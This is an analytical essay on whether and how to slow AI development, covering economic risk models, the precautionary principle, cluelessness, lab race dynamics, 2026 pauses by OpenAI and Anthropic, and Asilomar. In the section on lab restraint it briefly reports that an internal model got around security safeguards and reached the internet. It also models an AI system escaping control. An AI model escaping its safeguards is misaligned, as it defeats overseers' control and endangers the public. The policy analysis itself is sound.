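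The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. They assume that a disaster would cost one to five times the output of each affected sector, and that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. The second assumption is plausible for a danger researchers can find in a laboratory, but less so for one that appears only when millions of people use a product. They acknowledge that if early use teaches people to use the technology safely, it may be worth experimenting in a few sectors.

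In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it. The model is therefore about when hospitals, schools and banks should start using AI, and it gives no reason to stop laboratories from training better models. It supports releasing AI slowly and at different times for different uses, with the most dangerous uses last.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

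Acemoglu and Lensman ask when to adopt a dangerous technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether to use one at all if it might kill everyone. The answer depends mainly on how much people value extra income once they are fairly rich.

Economists use a number, *γ*, to describe how quickly extra income loses its value to a person. When *γ* is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount to their well-being whether they start poor or rich. When it is 2 or 3, extra income soon matters very little, and even infinite income produces only limited well-being. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person spends in a year, then calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

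| *γ* | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI makes income infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For *γ* of 2 or 3, which Jones finds more sensible, almost no amount of wealth justifies much risk. The lowest figure is close to the 2 percent that Aaronson would accept. But the acceptable risk rises to more than 25 percent if AI also halves the death rate, because people are then weighing the lives AI might save against the lives it might end. Those who want AI mainly for its cures therefore have a much better argument for taking the risk than those who want it for economic growth.

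Small changes in the risk also matter. In a simpler version of the model, with *γ* equal to 1, people should use the AI for 40 years if each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Over that time, income rises 55-fold and the chance that everyone dies is one in three. If the risk is 2 percent a year, people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Since nobody can currently distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk, a government can't use the model to decide what to do.

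The limits in the table also come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, and says that waiting might be the best choice. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, as in his figures, each year of delay would mean extra deaths equal to roughly 0.5 percent of the population. Counting lives alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. That condition is much easier to meet than the 29 percent limit suggests, provided people use the year to make AI safer.

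Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Jones also counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think that chance of extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to recover, and they would set lower limits.

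### When nobody can give a probability

All these calculations depend on a probability, and according to the lever argument nobody has a good one, but that is not always an obstacle. Suppose experts agree only that the technology in the worked example has a 1 to 20 percent chance of being bad. The expected value of acting at once then ranges from 89 to −120. Waiting for a conclusive answer is better across that whole range, so the experts don't need to settle on a number. If waiting would teach them nothing, they have to judge whether the probability is below about 9 percent, because acting is worthwhile only if it is.

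When people can't give even a useful range, they often appeal to a precautionary principle. The Namibian's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* says that the signers of the 2023 letter, who included Acemoglu, followed a version that calls for slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. Versions of the principle differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, says that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Most people who want to keep building more capable AI could accept that. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Häggström likewise puts it on AI developers.

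The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it also forbids doing nothing, because that might cause serious harm too. For example, a regulator that blocks a new drug because its side effects might kill people may leave others to die without it. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

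An AI model that finds software flaws, for example, may help criminals if its developer releases it, but hospitals may remain open to attack if the developer withholds it. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both releasing and withholding the model. Price's "big bang, low bar" avoids this problem only because it forbids nothing.

A defender could reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people believe this, and it might justify a company in declining to release a model. It is weaker support for a government ban, since banning a technology is also an action, and some people may die as a result.

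Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When people face several possible disasters and can't estimate their probabilities, he thinks it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. In the worked example, the worst result of acting is −1,000 and the worst result of never acting is 0, so maximin rules out acting. It would do so even if the gain were 999,000 and the loss extremely unlikely, just as it would rule out crossing the street if people applied it to every decision.

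The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions for using maximin in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls. Roughly, they are:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices could have unacceptable results.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

There is a reasonable case that superintelligence meets the first condition, and it clearly meets the third if extinction is possible. Irving and Cowen disagree about whether extinction is realistic, but many AI researchers take it seriously enough that a government could not dismiss it as science fiction.

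The condition about gains is the most difficult. Jones's results suggest that people in rich countries might meet it with respect to income, because more wealth would add little to their lives. A family in a poor country or anyone with a fatal illness could reasonably disagree, because the cautious choice guarantees them very little.

Maximin also supports waiting only if the worst result of waiting is tolerable. A one-year delay to one company's next model probably meets that condition, but an indefinite ban on all advanced AI may not, since it could leave people without a defense against another disaster, such as an engineered plague. The narrow principle therefore supports short delays before the most dangerous steps much better than it supports stopping permanently.

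### Effects that nobody can ever know

Many acts besides building AI have unknowable long-run effects, which is a deeper problem for the lever argument. Cowen's example is the printing press.

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this kind of ignorance is a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) illustrates the problem with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This changes when they both get home and slightly delays other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child it is. That child will do different things from the one who would otherwise have existed and will have different descendants, so after a few centuries the help may have led to a dictator or prevented one.

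Greaves explains why the good and bad effects of helping the old lady probably don't cancel out. If a person takes *n* steps, each equally likely to go left or right, their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of *n*. After 10,000 steps, it is about 80 steps. In the same way, the total effect of helping her will probably be far from zero, in one direction or the other.

Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide people's actions. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replies that this is too pessimistic, because some patterns of action tend to have better results than others, even if nobody can trace the results of one act. Greaves replies that decisions depend on expected value, and that unknowable effects don't change it. Helping the old lady might lead to a dictator, but so might walking past her, and there is no reason to think either is more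 likely to do so. The two possibilities therefore cancel in the calculation, even though the actual effects will not. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks people can safely ignore it.

Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when people have reasons to expect that one choice will have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population for generations. Some people argue that the world has too many people, and others that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

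A lever argument that relied only on unforeseeable effects would count against both helping an old lady across the road and leaving her there, because either choice has effects nobody can foresee. Its defenders therefore have to show that AI is different, and they usually point to its scale, speed or irreversibility.

Some decisions about AI differ from ordinary acts because people have specific reasons to expect harm from one choice and not the other. If a model is good at designing pathogens, releasing it makes an engineered pandemic more likely, and there is no equally good reason to think that withholding it would. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, makes a similar distinction. It sets aside acts with systematic long-run effects, such as work to prevent human extinction, before discussing ordinary acts like saving a child. The scale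 of AI's effects is not enough to make this distinction, because if Greaves is right, a small act can eventually change who is alive all over the world, and its effects may be just as large.

Speed can leave people less time to correct a mistake, though it doesn't make the distant future harder to know. Having less time matters for hacking and pathogens. It matters less for the use of AI in hospitals if Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions will change slowly.

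**Irreversibility** is the best of the three differences, but it needs a careful definition, because every act is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back in time. Here it should mean that later generations lose the freedom to solve their own problems. Helping the old lady doesn't take that freedom away. Human extinction would, and a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might. Most AI products carry no serious risk of either, so irreversibility justifies special caution about only some of them.

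Whether more capable AI will be good for the distant future is a case of complex cluelessness. It might protect humanity from plagues and other disasters, but it might also destroy humanity or make bad values permanent. The arguments on each side are quite different, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. The same is true of deciding not to build it, so this ignorance does not favor either choice.

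Waiting would also do little to reduce the uncertainty. If Gutenberg had put his press away for ten years, he would have been no closer to knowing whether printing would contribute to wars of religion. Waiting has option value only when the answer could arrive in time to affect the decision. A few months are often enough to find out whether a model's safeguards hold up against determined attackers, or to repair the software flaws it has discovered. Work like this is a much better reason to delay a model than the unpredictability of its long-term consequences.

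## Whether one developer's restraint changes anything

Even if a developer has a good reason to delay a model, a rival may release a similar one next month. Many people in the industry therefore argue that somebody will pull the lever anyway, so a careful developer should pull it first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a version of this argument in its list of objections to a slowdown. According to this objection, criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first".

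### Two developers

Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how well each outcome suits them, and higher is better.

| What they do | Ordinary race | Race that also endangers the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other slows | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

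In an ordinary race, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and score 2, though each would score 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI laboratories in the summer of 2026.

The last column takes 2 points from both developers whenever anyone races, to represent the chance that a system escapes control and harms the winner as much as the loser. Racing against a rival that slows is now a mistake, because it scores 2 instead of 3. Racing against a rival that races is still better than slowing, because the danger is there either way. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. (If a second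 racer added as much danger as the first, slowing would be better whatever the rival did.)

It helps if the developers can check on each other. Suppose the scores for an ordinary race are monthly, the race lasts a year, and each developer promises to slow for as long as the other does. A developer that cheats from the start gains a point a month until its rival notices, then loses a point a month because both are racing. It comes out ahead only if it hides the cheating for more than six months. But if a few weeks of secret work were enough to win outright, the checks would have to be much faster.

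### What the laboratories did after July

In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to slow down together before the government got involved.

The companies seemed to slow for a few weeks. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and in August *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. There was no formal agreement, and the lull was short. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6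 Astra, its best public model. Astra was released six days later, on September 3.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against the pressure they face, not fake, and said private companies should not be making this decision alone.

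According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had no financial reason to talk up the company's value, although he still owned part of OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helps people justify continuing.

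Two senior colleagues largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. For anyone who believes Hubinger's figure, the last column of the table applies. In that column, a developer has little to gain by racing alone and mainly needs to know that its rivals will slow down too.

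OpenAI and Anthropic released more models soon after endorsing pacing. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and concludes that people should ignore whatever the laboratories say about risk. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, replied to similar suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) by saying that every signer he knows is sincere.

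The releases don't show whether a developer sincerely wants everyone to slow down, because in an ordinary race a sincere developer would keep racing until the others agreed, just like one that was pretending. Lobbying is better evidence, because a sincere developer should welcome a law that also binds its rivals. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. These efforts fit the charge of insincerity, though a company can oppose a badly written bill in good faith. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block training as well as releases, but in February the company dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it set for itself.

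OpenAI also held back several times, usually after something had gone wrong. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also canceled a release that month. Amodei, however, said no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't tell whether it had, but evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

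The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's standing with investors. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons on any one day, but the rise does not support the idea that any sign of restraint lowers a developer's share price.

### How much time restraint buys

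Amodei says the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. AISI's July figure for the gap with open-weight models on hacking tasks was four to five months. If the leading company stopped and nobody else changed course, the next one would catch up within a few months. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies would probably catch up within a year.

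But the followers' speed depends partly on the leader. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of better American ones (distillation) or steal American research. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a US slowdown to slow China as well, though nobody has measured by how much.

The United States may also be able to recover a lost lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so Parrack estimates that the US laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, it could rebuild a lost six-month lead in less than seven months. The advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its chips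 and American companies did not.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have modeled how much delay several measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the first three estimates, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
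| Waiting 14 days before using each new model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Capping research on capabilities at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

These are rough medians from a model of events that haven't happened, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and no single company or country has a lead that long.

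The first row is also relevant to the worry that a pause stores up progress for a sudden jump. Anthropic's delay lasts at least 42 days, but on this estimate it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because researchers keep finding improvements that the postponed model can use. A longer pause of the same kind could store up much more progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year ban on large training runs, the first run afterwards would get nine times as much out of the same chips. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position.

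The worry is much weaker if the limit also covers research into better algorithms, because fewer improvements would then accumulate. Regulators could also raise the limit in steps when the pause ends. A jump is less dangerous if people have used the time to improve their safeguards, which is what Anthropic says its six weeks are for.

### What an agreement would need

Computing power is easier to monitor than ideas, because inspectors can count chips but a better algorithm may be only a few lines of code. Monitoring only chips would leave a serious gap, since Kaplan wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work.

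Larsen and Dean would therefore limit how companies use their chips. Each company would regularly disclose what share of its computing power goes to capabilities research, safety research and customers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. It could then earn more from its chips while slowing its capabilities research. The auditor would have to tell research from customers' work, since both can run on the same machines.

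Someone also has to respond when a company cheats. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their pausing scheme, from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one in which the law requires developers to run tests and pause. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is close to the voluntary version. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment.

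A US law to slow AI development would probably be popular. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI is developing too fast and 8 percent said it is developing too slowly. Such a law would solve the problem between American companies but not between countries, and neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its laboratories.

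Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If that is certain, racing is the better choice in both columns of the payoff table. But Bessent can't know that without making an offer. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show it is serious, then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. That plan would use up some of the American lead but provide the best available evidence about what China would do.

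### Asilomar

Biologists once paused some of their own research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after other scientists objected, so one laboratory's restraint came before the wider pause. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work in secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the fears proved exaggerated.

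The biologists had a much easier task. Most of them depended on public grants, which a government could withdraw, and almost no companies were yet competing to sell the results. They could also limit the harm, because they could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent test for a highly capable AI system.

Asilomar also gives little reason to expect restraint from rival governments. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting to use genetic engineering to develop weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, took effect a month after the conference, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet program grew for years.

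### "It makes no difference" and "so I may proceed"

Even if a developer's rivals would reach the same point two months later, that alone doesn't justify going ahead. If ten companies reasoned this way, all ten would proceed, and each could truthfully say that stopping alone would have changed little. Similarly, someone who buys a stolen car isn't excused because another buyer was waiting.

A better argument is that a careful developer improves the outcome by building more capable AI first. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job at a weapons laboratory that will otherwise go to someone more enthusiastic. If only results matter, George should take it, but Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's particular responsibility for his own actions. An AI company has an additional problem, because joining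 the race may make its competitors go faster.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Let *w* be the probability that Anthropic builds it first if it races, and let *d* be the number of percentage points by which its racing lowers the chance of a good result, whoever wins. That chance is 60 percent if Anthropic stays out and 60 + 20*w* − *d* percent if it races. If *w* is one half, racing is better only if *d* is below 10. Nobody has measured *d*, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so it is not zero.

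Amodei thinks Anthropic makes up for this through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence.

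If Anthropic's example is as powerful as Amodei says, its restraint should influence other companies too. There are some signs of this. Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and about two weeks later the White House accord called for them across the industry. OpenAI had its own incidents, so the timing doesn't prove Anthropic was the cause. But a company that says its good practices spread through the industry can't easily claim that its decision to slow down would change nothing.

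Fear of careless rivals also justifies less than people often claim. It may be a reason to keep up with them, but not to go faster than that requires. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that wanted everyone to slow down could also let auditors in, support laws that would bind it, and promise to slow down if its rivals did, all without falling behind.

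An individual researcher is easier to replace than a leading company, so the claim that leaving changes little is more plausible for Coxon than for Anthropic. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. They can call for different conditions without resigning. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and confirmed much of what he had said.
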